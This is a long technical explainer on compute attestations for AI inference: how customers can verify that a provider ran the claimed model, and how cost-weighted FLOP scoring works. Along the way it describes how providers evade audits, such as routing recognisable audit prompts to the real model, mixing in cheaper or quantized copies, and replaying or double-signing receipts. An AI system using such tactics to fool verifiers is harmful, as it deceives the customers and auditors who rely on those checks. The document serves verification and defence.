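# Compute attestations and cost-weighted scoring: showing that an AI system performed a claimed computation

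## What a compute attestation is, and the background needed to judge one

A compute attestation is a checkable statement that a named party ran a named computation. The computation is usually inference, which means running a trained AI model on a request to produce an answer. The prover, usually the company that hosts the model, makes the statement, and the verifier checks it. Customers need such statements because they send text to a provider's programming interface (API) and get text back without seeing the machine that produced it.

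A provider bills a customer for 1,000 requests, each with 2,000 tokens of prompt and 500 tokens of answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). The contract names a model with 70 billion parameters and open weights, which anyone may download. The provider also has an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both models are dense, meaning that each uses all of its parameters on every token, and the work per token grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. The smaller model therefore needs about 8/70, or 11%, of the work. If the provider secretly uses the smaller model and charges the full price, it keeps most of the money it would have spent on computing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives this swap as its first example of model substitution.

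The customer might detect a swap across many answers but would struggle to detect it from any one. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the 70B version got about 88% right against about 65% for the 8B version. The larger model is therefore only 1.35 times as likely as the smaller to give a correct answer, and the smaller is only about three times as likely to give a wrong one. Writing style is a better clue. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, a trained classifier correctly distinguished larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Over 1,000 answers, such a classifier would probably reveal that the smaller model had produced them all, provided the customer had samples from both models to train it on.

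But a provider can send only some requests to the cheap model. Cai and colleagues found that a statistical test on the text did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy of the original model. The provider can also watch for audit questions and route those to the real model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that this defeats any audit built on a recognisable set of prompts, and that keeping the prompts secret only delays the attack. Because providers can evade audits in these ways, there is interest in evidence about the computation itself.

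### Who wants the evidence

API customers have some reason to worry that they aren't getting the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three popular "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The audit covered only three of the 17 shadow APIs it identified, so the results may not represent the whole market. A failed fingerprint test also does not prove that a reseller substituted another model.

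A 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, cited in Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some of these vendors may have been honest, since Wu and colleagues note that the right weights can produce measurably different text when run on different serving software.

The problem is worse when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, buy computation from one another. According to GPU-Bridge's *Compute Attestation*, the buying agent has only the reply afterwards. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds on which one agent might trust another and finds none sufficient alone. An agent's description of itself is easy to produce and unverified. Ratings are vulnerable to collusion and to Sybil attacks, in which one party gains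 influence by posing as many. For actions with serious consequences, Hu and Rong propose relying on cryptographic proof and on money that an agent forfeits if it cheats.

Networks that pool GPUs from strangers need evidence that the work was done before they pay for it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one such network, in which several validators share the job of checking each machine to make it harder for any one party to falsify the result.

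A cheating API provider claims more computation than it did. Regulators tend to face the opposite problem, because an operator under a treaty might hide some of its computation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) starts from an outside observer's need to confirm that a hardware operator is not running prohibited workloads. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

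Anyone who ranks providers by past work must also decide how much each piece of work should count. Counting jobs is a poor measure, since a thousand one-line replies from a tiny model take very little computation. Cost-weighted scoring gives a computation more credit when its reference cost is higher and the evidence for it is better. The reference cost is the cost of the claimed computation under a public rule fixed in advance, regardless of what the prover says it spent. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. In the example, a provider that ran the 8B model and claimed the 70B one would collect almost nine times the credit it had earned. Weighting by cost raises the reward for lying, so it needs better evidence than a plain count does.

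### What happens when a model answers a request

A language model's weights are the parameters counted above, which are numbers set by training. Software splits the input text into tokens and runs them through the model's layers, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token.

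Each request in the example has two phases. In the prompt phase, called prefill, the model processes all 2,000 prompt tokens together and the software stores intermediate results for later use. In the generation phase, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, because every new token depends on the ones before it. The batch of 1,000 requests has 2 million prompt tokens and 500,000 generated tokens in total. Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, stress that the cost of a token varies with the phase, the length of the text, the other requests on the machine and the hardware. A public rule for reference cost has to leave out much of this variation.

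The software usually picks the next token at random according to the probabilities. (Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.) The random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the provider's draws. *DiFR* (2025), which checks answers with a trusted copy of the model, treats the seed as part of what a provider must specify, along with the weights, the numerical precision and the sampling settings. An outsider can run such a check in the running example because the model's weights are open. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a customer of a closed-weight model never has the weights, the full context and the seed that the check requires.

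An attestation that names the model but omits its numerical precision leaves the provider free to substitute a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits, they take up 35. Quantization is an ordinary engineering choice because it makes a model cheaper to run and often leaves it nearly as good, but a quantized copy is also very hard to detect from its text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from the text of their 8-bit copies, and every accuracy was within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

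### Why two honest machines can disagree

Even with the right weights, prompt, precision and seed, a verifier who runs the request again often gets a different answer.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A forward pass contains many long sums, which GPUs split into pieces and compute in parallel. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that software libraries choose different splits on different chips, and that the chips' specialised matrix units round in undocumented ways that vary by generation. The split can also change on a single chip, because providers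 process several customers' requests together and the size of that batch affects the order of the additions, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes.

The resulting differences are tiny and mostly have no effect. But when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two texts may differ from that token on. Cooper and colleagues report an earlier study in which Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware and software configurations. Reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem, within roughly the first 100 tokens. Cai and colleagues compared greedy answers from several API services with their own local runs on 100 prompts and never got an exact match.

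So a verifier who insists on identical text will accuse honest providers. One remedy is to accept small numerical differences, but the verifier must then decide how small, since a generous tolerance may let a quantized copy through. Another is to fix the order of the additions. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that do this for a model's linear layers, which account for most of the computation, and got bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

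### Hashes, signatures and the chance of being fooled

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The provider in the example could publish the hash of its 140-gigabyte weight file, and anyone who had downloaded the model could hash their copy and compare the two.

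A commitment is a short value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. The prover typically hashes the data together with a random number, which stops outsiders from testing guesses, and publishes the result. The prover later reveals some or all of the data, but can't change it after publishing the hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys a method in which the provider commits once to the weights and then, for each answer, to every intermediate value of the forward pass. The verifier chooses which values to inspect only after these commitments are made.

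To use digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly the bytes being checked, but the signed statement may still be false. The verifier must also know whose key it is. Chueayen (2026) warns in *AI Attestation Receipts* that a key carried inside a receipt establishes the receipt's integrity but not the issuer's identity.

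Soundness error is the probability that a check accepts a false claim from a cheating prover. If one check misses a cheat half the time, 20 independent checks all miss it with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A soundness figure may cover only some kinds of cheating. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines full soundness, which holds against any adversary, and a weaker kind that holds only against provers who use a different model from a specified class. The 8B swap falls under the weaker kind. False alarms against honest provers are a separate error, and a test can lower one error rate by raising the other. Bruckner identifies models by their answers to requests such as "name a random number", and with about 120 one-word queries both error rates are 10.6%. The impostors in that test were other models that were not trying to pass as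 the claimed one.

Stronger evidence comes from hardware or more complex mathematics. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a chip that isolates a program and can sign a report of what it loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a provider could prove that it ran the committed model while keeping the weights secret. Proof of work is easily checked evidence that someone probably did a certain amount of computation. One example is a number whose hash begins with many zeros, which can be found only by trial and error.

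### One name for two kinds of evidence

People use "compute attestation" both for a signed receipt and for something much stronger. GPU-Bridge uses it to mean the receipt, a signed record that ties the hash of a request to the hash of the reply, with a model name and a time. The company says this does not prove correct computation. In the running example, the provider could run the 8B model, hash its reply, and sign a record that names the 70B model, and the receipt would still pass every check.

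The receipt is still useful, because a provider that has signed a false statement will find it hard to disown once other evidence turns up. This depends on the type of signature. GPU-Bridge also permits HMAC, a code computed with a secret key that the checking party must hold too. A customer who can check such a code can also forge one, so the code would not prove to a third party that the provider made the statement.

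The GPU network io.net uses nearly the same words for hardware-backed evidence. Its guide *Confidential Compute Attestation* shows customers how to verify that a rented GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip with confidential computing switched on. A companion page, *Don't Trust, Verify*, adds a fresh number that the customer chooses, which stops a provider from replaying an old report. It also adds signatures that tie each response to the attested machine. This evidence is far harder to fake, but a genuine chip will run an 8B model as easily as a 70B one, so the evidence has to cover the loaded model as well as the machine.

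*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) is a draft that tries to join the two. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Software inside a TEE signs the receipt, which refers to the hardware's own report. Tsyrulnikov notes that the hashes of the request and response do not prove that the model produced that response, and that the current version covers the processor's TEE but not the GPU, where a 70B model would normally run.

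A buyer who is told that an answer is "attested" should therefore ask what would have to fail for a false claim to get through. The bare receipt relies only on the provider's honesty. A TEE attestation relies on the chip maker's keys, the firmware, the physical protection of the chip, and the link between the hardware report and the model.

No standard combines either kind of attestation with cost-weighted scoring. The AIR draft has fields for running time and peak memory, which the workload itself reports, but none for the resources the computation should have required. Anyone who wants such a score has to combine published checking methods with their own weighting rule.

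## Writing the claim: what the attestation has to establish

The statement "The provider ran the 70B model on these 1,000 requests" contains seven claims, and a provider can make any one of them false while the other six are true. No published standard lists them in this form. The list below combines what existing receipt formats cover with what their designers acknowledge they leave out.

1. The named provider ran the computation. A reseller makes this false by forwarding the requests to another company, even if that company runs the right model correctly. The buyer's prompts have then gone to a company it never approved, and a ranking would credit the reseller with someone else's capacity.

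2. The computation used the named model and settings. The provider might load a fine-tuned copy of the 70B model and pass its weights off as the original's. The copy is the same size, so the work is the same, and the answers really do follow from the weights it loaded.

3. The recorded input and output are the ones the buyer sent and received. As Guan (2026) notes in *AEX*, a proposed signing extension for model APIs, software between the customer and the model may rewrite prompts or add instructions. If a gateway does this and the provider records the altered prompt, the model has faithfully answered a question that the buyer did not ask.

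4. The output follows from that model, those settings and that input. A provider could run everything correctly and then edit the answer, say to recommend an advertiser's product.

5. The provider really did the work. If a buyer repeats an earlier request with greedy decoding, the provider can return the stored answer. The answer is right, but the provider has computed nothing new.

6. The record is fresh and counts only once. A provider could submit the same batch to a ranking twice and collect double credit for work it did once.

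7. The computation served the stated purpose. A company might tell a regulator that the 1,000 requests came from customers when it was really producing training text for a new model. A buyer and provider with the same owner could also trade pointless requests to raise the provider's score.

An API customer may care only about which model ran and what it output. A cost-weighted score also depends on how much computation was done and on counting that computation only once. Receipt formats handle these last two requirements worst.

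### Correct answers that cost nothing

Evidence that an answer is correct is not evidence that the computational work was done, or vice versa, even though honest computation involves both. A single matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of the computation in a forward pass, shows why.

Multiplying two n × n matrices entry by entry takes about 2n³ operations, because the product has n² entries and each needs n multiplications and n − 1 additions. For n = 4,096, that is about 137 billion operations. If the first matrix is all zeros, the product is too, whatever the second matrix contains. A provider that notices this can write down the answer after reading about 17 million entries, without multiplying anything. A verifier who repeats the full multiplication will find that the answer is correct. If the public rule gives credit for 2n³ operations, the provider receives credit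 for about 137 billion operations it didn't perform.

Conversely, a provider may do all 137 billion operations and still return a wrong product because a memory fault changed one digit.

Real prompts don't produce all-zero matrices, but a provider that can influence its own inputs has a reason to look for ones that need less computation. Some proof-of-work schemes remove this shortcut by mixing random numbers into the matrices first. Storing answers to common requests also skips work, but it is sensible engineering, and a buyer who only wants answers may be glad of the lower price. The attestation should therefore make clear whether the provider claims to have delivered an answer or to have performed the computation.

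### The signed receipt as a base case

GPU-Bridge's proposal of March 2026 is about the simplest attestation anyone could build. It has five fields. For one request in the running example, they might look like this:

```
input_hash    SHA-256 of the raw request (2,000-token prompt)
output_hash   SHA-256 of the raw response (500-token answer)
model_id      "example-70b"
timestamp     2026-12-01 10:15:00 UTC
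signature     HMAC-SHA256 or Ed25519, over the fields above
```

The provider returns the receipt in an HTTP header, a line of metadata sent with the response, so buyers who don't want it can ignore it. The full batch produces 1,000 receipts.

The buyer can confirm the two hashes by hashing its own copies of the request and response. If the buyer knows whose key it is, an Ed25519 signature shows who made the statement. But the model name is text that the provider typed in, and the time comes from the provider's own clock. The receipt therefore proves only that the provider said, on or about 1 December, that the 70B model produced this response to this request.

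Adding more fields doesn't help much if they all come from the same party. Tsyrulnikov's AIR draft has 18 fields, and Tsyrulnikov sorts them by what a reader could use to corroborate them. Twelve, including the model name and the time, are backed only by the software that signs the receipt. A buyer can compare four others with something it holds or can look up: the hashes of the model, request and response, and a random number that the buyer supplied. The remaining two are meaningful only after someone has verified a separate report signed by the hardware. Tsyrulnikov also notes that an earlier version of the IETF's token format had a field for a device's self-reported security level. The working group removed it because self-reporting a security level proves nothing.

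*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a general remedy for self-reporting, which is to get the record from someone who was present but is independent of the party it describes. In its protocol, Sello, the services that an AI agent calls sign receipts of what they observed, so a compromised agent can't forge its own history. This works less well for bought computation, because the service is the party under suspicion and its signature only gives the buyer the base-case receipt again. The buyer is independent but never sees the machine. Since no independent witness was there when the model ran, the missing evidence has to come from the hardware, from a mathematical proof, or from redoing some of the work.

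GPU-Bridge suggests that third parties could re-run deterministic services, such as text recognition and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), which it estimates make up about 40% of typical GPU services. This is a little optimistic, because embeddings consist of floating-point numbers, and rounding differences between GPUs can completely change an embedding's hash. An exact comparison is safe only when the verifier reproduces the provider's arithmetic exactly.

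### Why the choice of signature matters

GPU-Bridge says that the provider "cannot later deny" a signed receipt. This is true of only one of its two signature options.

HMAC-SHA256 produces a code by hashing the message with a secret key, then hashing the result with the key again. Checking the code requires repeating the calculation with the same key. Suppose the buyer finds good evidence that the 8B model wrote the answers, and takes the receipt and the key to an arbitrator. The code matches, but the provider will say that the buyer typed "example-70b" into a blank receipt and computed the code itself. The arbitrator can't tell whether this happened, because the buyer has had the key all along. If only the provider had the key, the buyer could not have forged the receipt, but it could not have checked it either.

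An Ed25519 receipt avoids this problem because the buyer and the arbitrator can both verify it with the provider's public key, but neither could have made it. Settling a dispute before a third party requires a public-key signature of this kind.

HMAC is good enough when a company is checking its own machines and doesn't need to convince anyone else. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the IETF's general design for remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, allows a verifier to rely on shared secret keys, which HMAC uses.

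A provider that signed with Ed25519 can still claim that someone stole its key. xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, warns that whoever holds a stolen key can forge receipts for as long as the key is valid. An independent timestamp helps by showing which receipts existed before the theft. The same draft notes that genuine old receipts may become impossible to check if a provider retires a key and deletes it from its public record. A buyer should therefore keep its own copy of the public key.

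### What a usable receipt needs

The base receipt hashes the raw request, so a gateway that reorders the fields of a message in JSON (the usual text format for API requests) changes the hash without changing the meaning. Guan converts each message to a standard form before hashing it. The buyer chooses which fields the hash covers, and can also make the hash cover the absence of a particular field, so that a gateway can't add that field undetected. The buyer can also mark attestation as required, in which case a provider that can't supply it should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

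Answers often arrive in pieces, and Guan's design links the pieces in a chain. Let Hᵢ be the hash of piece number i together with its number. The chain starts from a hash of the request, and each step computes

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two strings. The provider signs the final value. If anyone drops, changes or reorders a piece, the buyer's own calculation gives a different final value. Guan is clear that none of this proves which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt.

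The receipt also needs a nonce, a random number that the buyer picks for each request. Without one, a provider that gets the same audit question every week can reuse last week's answer and receipt. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) requires at least 64 bits of randomness, which allows about 18 billion billion values, too many for a provider to prepare for in advance. Tsyrulnikov points out that the nonce has to come from the party checking freshness. A later auditor who didn't see the buyer choose the nonce can't use it to check freshness and needs an independent timestamp.

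A nonce makes the receipt fresh, but the provider can still attach that receipt to a stored answer. For the computation to be fresh too, the nonce has to affect it, for example by seeding the random choice of tokens. Even then, the provider could reuse stored results from processing the prompt.

The receipt should contain a commitment to the weights instead of a model name. Tsyrulnikov's format allows a hash of a single file, of several files joined together, or of a manifest that lists a hash for each file. A manifest suits a 70B model, whose 140 gigabytes usually come in many files, and it can cover the tokenizer too. But the hash identifies the files on disk, and serving software can quantize weights as it loads them, so a provider could truthfully commit to the 16-bit files and then run the model at 4 bits.

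The receipt therefore has to state the number format the model ran in and the sampling settings. A separate Internet-Draft by Sharif binds each output to the model version and the deployment configuration, and lists silent degradation of a model among its threats. The current AIR draft leaves sampling settings to a future version. Tsyrulnikov cautions that these settings would still be the provider's own statements, because a verifier usually can't reproduce the run exactly. They are worth including even so, because a specific false statement is easier to disprove than a vague one.

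Hashing all these parts into one value would be awkward if any of them changed often. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, use a Merkle tree, which hashes items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. They put the environment, hardware, model and software libraries under one root, so a provider that updates a library doesn't have to hash the weights again. The same structure would reduce the number of signatures in the running example, because the provider could sign one root for all 1,000 receipts. Ten hashes, or 320 bytes, would then show that a given receipt belongs to the batch, because ten levels of pairs hold up to 1,024 items.

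To prevent double counting, a claim needs a unique job number. Tsyrulnikov gives each receipt a random 16-byte identifier and recommends that verifiers reject repeats. This stops a provider from submitting one receipt twice, but a dishonest provider can still issue two receipts with different identifiers for the same run. xkumakichi suggests detecting duplicates by signature, or by the combination of agent, task hash and time. A provider can get past both checks by signing the same work again with a new time.

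It is safer to let the buyer choose the number and sign it before the work starts. In *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), the buyer first signs a request that names the provider and includes a nonce and an expiry time. The provider may then issue only one signed result for that request. Anyone who awards credit can keep a list of the requests that have already earned it. Two separate rankings would have to share that list or require each request to name the ranking it counts towards.

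### The buyer's signature

*Trustchain protocol* (Pouwelse, 2018) proposed a ledger that records transactions between pairs of parties without a central record-keeper. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) extends it and adds a trust score. Each participant keeps a numbered chain of records, and each record contains the hash of the one before. A transaction takes two half-blocks. One party signs the first, a proposal, and the other signs the second, an agreement that repeats the proposal's details and points back to it.

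If a provider later deletes or alters its half, the buyer still has the other. Two kinds of fraud also leave evidence. A participant may sign two different records with the same sequence number, which means it is keeping two versions of its history, or it may sign conflicting agreements to a single proposal. In Iftode's scheme, either fraud cuts the participant's trust score to zero.

The order of signing matters when applying this to inference. In Iftode's recommended set-up, the buyer writes the proposal before sending the request, and the agreement has to copy the proposal exactly, so neither can contain a hash of the answer, which doesn't exist when the proposal is written. The provider could instead write the proposal after it finishes, and the buyer could sign the agreement on receiving the answer. Mih's sequence also works. In it, the buyer signs the request, the provider signs a result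 that refers to the request, and each acknowledges the other's statement.

Participants can also record actions without a counterparty. Iftode gives these self-signed records no credit for connections or for variety of partners, since anyone could write as many as they liked. The owner could also rewrite the entire chain and sign it again, so Iftode recommends having an outside timestamping service or public log certify the latest hash every 100 records or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Certification still can't reveal actions that the owner never recorded.

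The buyer's signature is good evidence about the request, the response and the number of jobs. It provides almost no evidence about the model or the work, because the buyer could not see either. As xkumakichi states, two signatures bind both parties to the same record, but they do not make the record true or rule out collusion. In Mih's draft, a party that acknowledges the other's statement confirms only that it received the statement, and can still dispute the contents.

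A buyer may also take the answers and then refuse to sign. In xkumakichi's format, the provider can still publish the receipt with only its own signature. A receipt with one signature should count for less in scoring than one with two. xkumakichi calls treating them alike "a security mistake", though the draft leaves the size of the difference to whoever runs the system.

With these additions, the receipt for one request looks like this:

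```
job_number          chosen by the buyer
nonce               chosen by the buyer
model_commitment    hash of a manifest of the 70B weights and tokenizer
number_format       16-bit
settings            temperature, seed, maximum length
input_commitment    hash of the request in standard form
output_commitment   final value of the response chain
token_counts        2,000 prompt, 500 output
stated_purpose      customer request
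timestamp           provider's clock, plus an outside timestamp
provider_signature  Ed25519
buyer_signature     Ed25519, over the same record
```

Someone who holds only the hashes can work out a reference cost from the token counts, and the buyer can recount the tokens before signing. *Proof of Compute* (AI x Crypto Systems) suggests adding a field with the exact claim a reader may repeat, along with a list of claims the receipt does not support. For this receipt, the permitted claim would be that the provider states it ran the committed model, and that the buyer confirms the request and the response.

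### How the receipt fits the IETF's roles and token format

Birkholz and colleagues divide remote attestation into roles. An Attester produces evidence about itself. A Verifier appraises the evidence and passes its result to a Relying Party, which uses it to decide what to do. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the Attester's ability to report accurately, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the values that the evidence should match. In the running example, the Attester is the provider's machine and the Relying Party is the buyer. The chip maker would be the Endorser, and whoever published the 70B model could provide its correct hash. A buyer that does its own checking is also the Verifier.

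The base receipt fits this scheme badly because it has no Endorser and the software that ran the job also reports on it. Birkholz and colleagues expect each layer of a system to measure the next one before starting it. For instance, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system. Trust in the system then depends on the bottom layer, which is the hardest to alter.

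The layers cover only the machine, however. Lundblade and colleagues specify that the "entity" in an Entity Attestation Token, the IETF's standard format for this kind of evidence, is never a person or an organisation. Even a perfect token can identify a particular chip in a data centre but not the company that operates the chip. To show who ran the job, the provider needs separate evidence, such as a certificate that ties its signing key to its legal name.

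The token is a signed set of named values, none of which the standard requires. Designers write profiles, such as AIR, that fix the fields for a particular use. AIR's own fields for software measurements may be temporary, because Tsyrulnikov was waiting for a standard way to express them. That standard, Frost (2026), *EAT Measured Component*, came out in July. AIR and the drafts by Mih, Iftode and xkumakichi are all Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed, so for now it is safer to borrow their ideas than to depend on their exact formats.

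### Which evidence supports which claim

Even with the fuller receipt, the reader has only the provider's word for the model, the calculation and the work. Five kinds of evidence can fill some of these gaps: re-execution, signed hardware reports, zero-knowledge proofs, proof of work, and cost-weighted sampling, which checks parts of the computation chosen with probability proportional to their reference cost. No published comparison covers all five against these claims, so the entries below are derived from how each method works. None of the five can detect double counting without a job number and a shared list of the numbers already used.

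| Claim | Re-execution | Signed hardware report | Zero-knowledge proof | Cost-weighted sampling | Proof of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The named provider ran it | No | Identifies the machine, not the company | No | No | No |
| It used the named model and settings | Yes, within a numerical tolerance | If the report covers the loaded weights and settings | Yes, if the proof covers both | Yes, with some chance of missing a swap | No |
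| The recorded input and output are the buyer's | Only with the buyer's copies | If the buyer's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE | Only with the buyer's copies | Only with the buyer's copies | No |
| The output follows from them | Yes, within a numerical tolerance | If the attested software is sound and the report covers the GPU | Yes | Yes, with some chance of missing an error | No |
| The provider did the work | No | If the attested software rules out shortcuts | No | No | Yes, with high probability |
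| The record is fresh | No | If the report includes the buyer's nonce | If the proof includes the buyer's nonce | No | If the puzzle depends on the buyer's nonce |
| It served the stated purpose | No | No | No | No | No |

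## Calculating what the claimed computation should cost

A receipt with a committed model and accurate token counts is enough to calculate a reference cost without asking the provider how much computing it did. The provider's own figure would be a bad basis for credit even if it were true. Suppose two providers answer the same 1,000 requests, but one uses twice as many GPU-hours because its software is inefficient. A score based on reported GPU-hours would give the less efficient provider twice the credit. A dishonest provider could also make up its figure.

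The reference cost avoids both problems because it depends only on the job the provider claims, though it can't show whether the provider ran that job.

### Two operations per parameter per token

In a forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running sum. Each token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives a matching count for the three matrices that prepare a token for attention, the step in which the model relates it to earlier tokens. In a layer of width h, each matrix has h² weights, and the paper counts 6h² operations per token for all three, or two per weight.

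A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2NT floating-point operations for a request of T tokens, where T includes both prompt and generated tokens.

| | 70B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| Per request (2,500 tokens) | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10¹³ FLOP |
| Batch of 1,000 requests | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |

The swap therefore saves about 89% of the computation.

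The 2NT formula leaves out part of attention. The model compares each token with every token before it, then mixes the earlier tokens' values according to the result. These steps multiply intermediate results by each other, so they don't show up in a count of weights. For a token with c tokens of context, each step takes about 2ch operations per layer. With L layers, that comes to 4Lhc for the token and about 2LhT² for the whole request. The full estimate is

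C ≈ 2NT + 2LhT².

A typical 70B model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. With those values, the attention term for one request is 8.2 × 10¹² FLOP, or 2.3% of the total from the weights. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. By that standard, we can ignore attention in the running example.

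The attention term can't be ignored for longer requests. It passes 5% of the model's other FLOPs at about 5,300 tokens and nearly equals them at 100,000. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses a formula that omits this term and acknowledges the omission, but its upper estimate assumes sequences of 100,000 tokens. At that length, the formula would miss nearly half the FLOPs for a 70B model of the shape above. Attention can also make a few long sequences account for most of the FLOPs even when short ones supply most of the tokens, as in a training batch that *NSP* (2026) analyses.

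### Choosing the unit

FLOP is one of four plausible units. Each rewards something different, and a provider can inflate any of them.

| Unit | What it rewards | How a provider could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP, by formula | Large models and long texts | Overstate the tokens or the active parameters |
| GPU-seconds on a named chip | Jobs that tie up scarce hardware | Run slowly, if the provider keeps the clock |
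| Energy | Jobs that use a lot of electricity | Use old chips, or include idle machines in the reading |
| Market price | Work that buyers will pay for | Raise its prices, or buy from itself |

A FLOP count gives equal weight to prompt tokens and output tokens, although they take very different amounts of time. The hardware has to read all 140 gigabytes of weights from memory to generate one token for one customer. At 3 terabytes per second this takes about 47 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The 2,000 prompt tokens can share one read because the model processes them together. In the running example, the answer may well take most of the time even though the prompt accounts for 80% of the FLOP.

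GPU-seconds capture this difference, but they also depend on the software and on how many customers share each read. For a usable table, an independent party would need to time each model on a named chip with a fixed batch size, and repeat the timings whenever the software improved substantially.

Energy is a good measure of computation for one model on one machine. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found that the energy needed to generate an answer grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Energy is harder to compare across different machines, because a provider with efficient chips would get less credit for the same answers.

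Market price is the easiest measure of cost to look up, but the least informative about computation. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent similar GPT-4o workloads to ten resellers. Eight followed their published rates exactly, and even among these the most expensive charged about 4.5 times as much as the cheapest. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more than their published rates implied.

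FLOP seems the best unit for a score that strangers must be able to recompute, because anyone with an open model's configuration and the token counts will get the same answer. If the score is meant to track the provider's expenses, the table can give output tokens a fixed multiplier. A network can also define its own unit, as Gonka does. Closed models are harder to score because outsiders don't know the parameter count. The provider would have to disclose it to whoever maintains the table, or accept a rate based on independent timings.

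### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token, N in the formula is 17 billion. Using the total would overstate the computation more than 23-fold. The receipt should also commit to the number of experts per token, since a provider could save work by using fewer than the model's designers intended.

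**Cached prompts** can greatly reduce the computation a batch requires. Suppose all 1,000 requests begin with the same 1,500 tokens of instructions. A provider can process the instructions once, store the intermediate results and reuse them 999 times, which removes 60% of the batch's computation. Later tokens still attend to the stored ones, so the attention term for the later tokens remains. A score for services delivered could still count the instructions in every request, but a score for work performed should count them only once.

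The cached-token count is hard to check from outside. In the GPT-4o test by Lin and colleagues, about half the input tokens on the official API came from a cache, while seven of the ten resellers reported no cached tokens. Those seven may have reprocessed every input token, or they may have used a cache and kept the savings.

**Speculative decoding** uses a method that needs little computation to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses. Wu and Deng describe this as doing extra computation in exchange for fewer slow steps of the main model. Suppose the 8B model drafts four tokens, and the 70B model checks them in one pass over five positions, accepts two and adds one of its own. Together, the two models perform about 7.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP to deliver three tokens, which would normally need 4.2 × 10¹¹. The table should give credit for the three tokens and none for the rejected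 drafts, or providers would profit from guessing badly. Because the provider may be using an 8B model to draft tokens, finding one on its machine doesn't prove a swap.

**Low-precision arithmetic** reduces the chip time each operation takes without changing the number of operations. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally whatever its precision, because a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. That makes sense for judging how capable a trained model might be, but less sense for crediting inference. Halving the precision typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware, according to the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. With equal counting, a provider that switches from 16 bits to 8 without disclosing it would keep its full credit for roughly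 half the chip time. A separate row for each number format solves this, provided the evidence shows which format ran.

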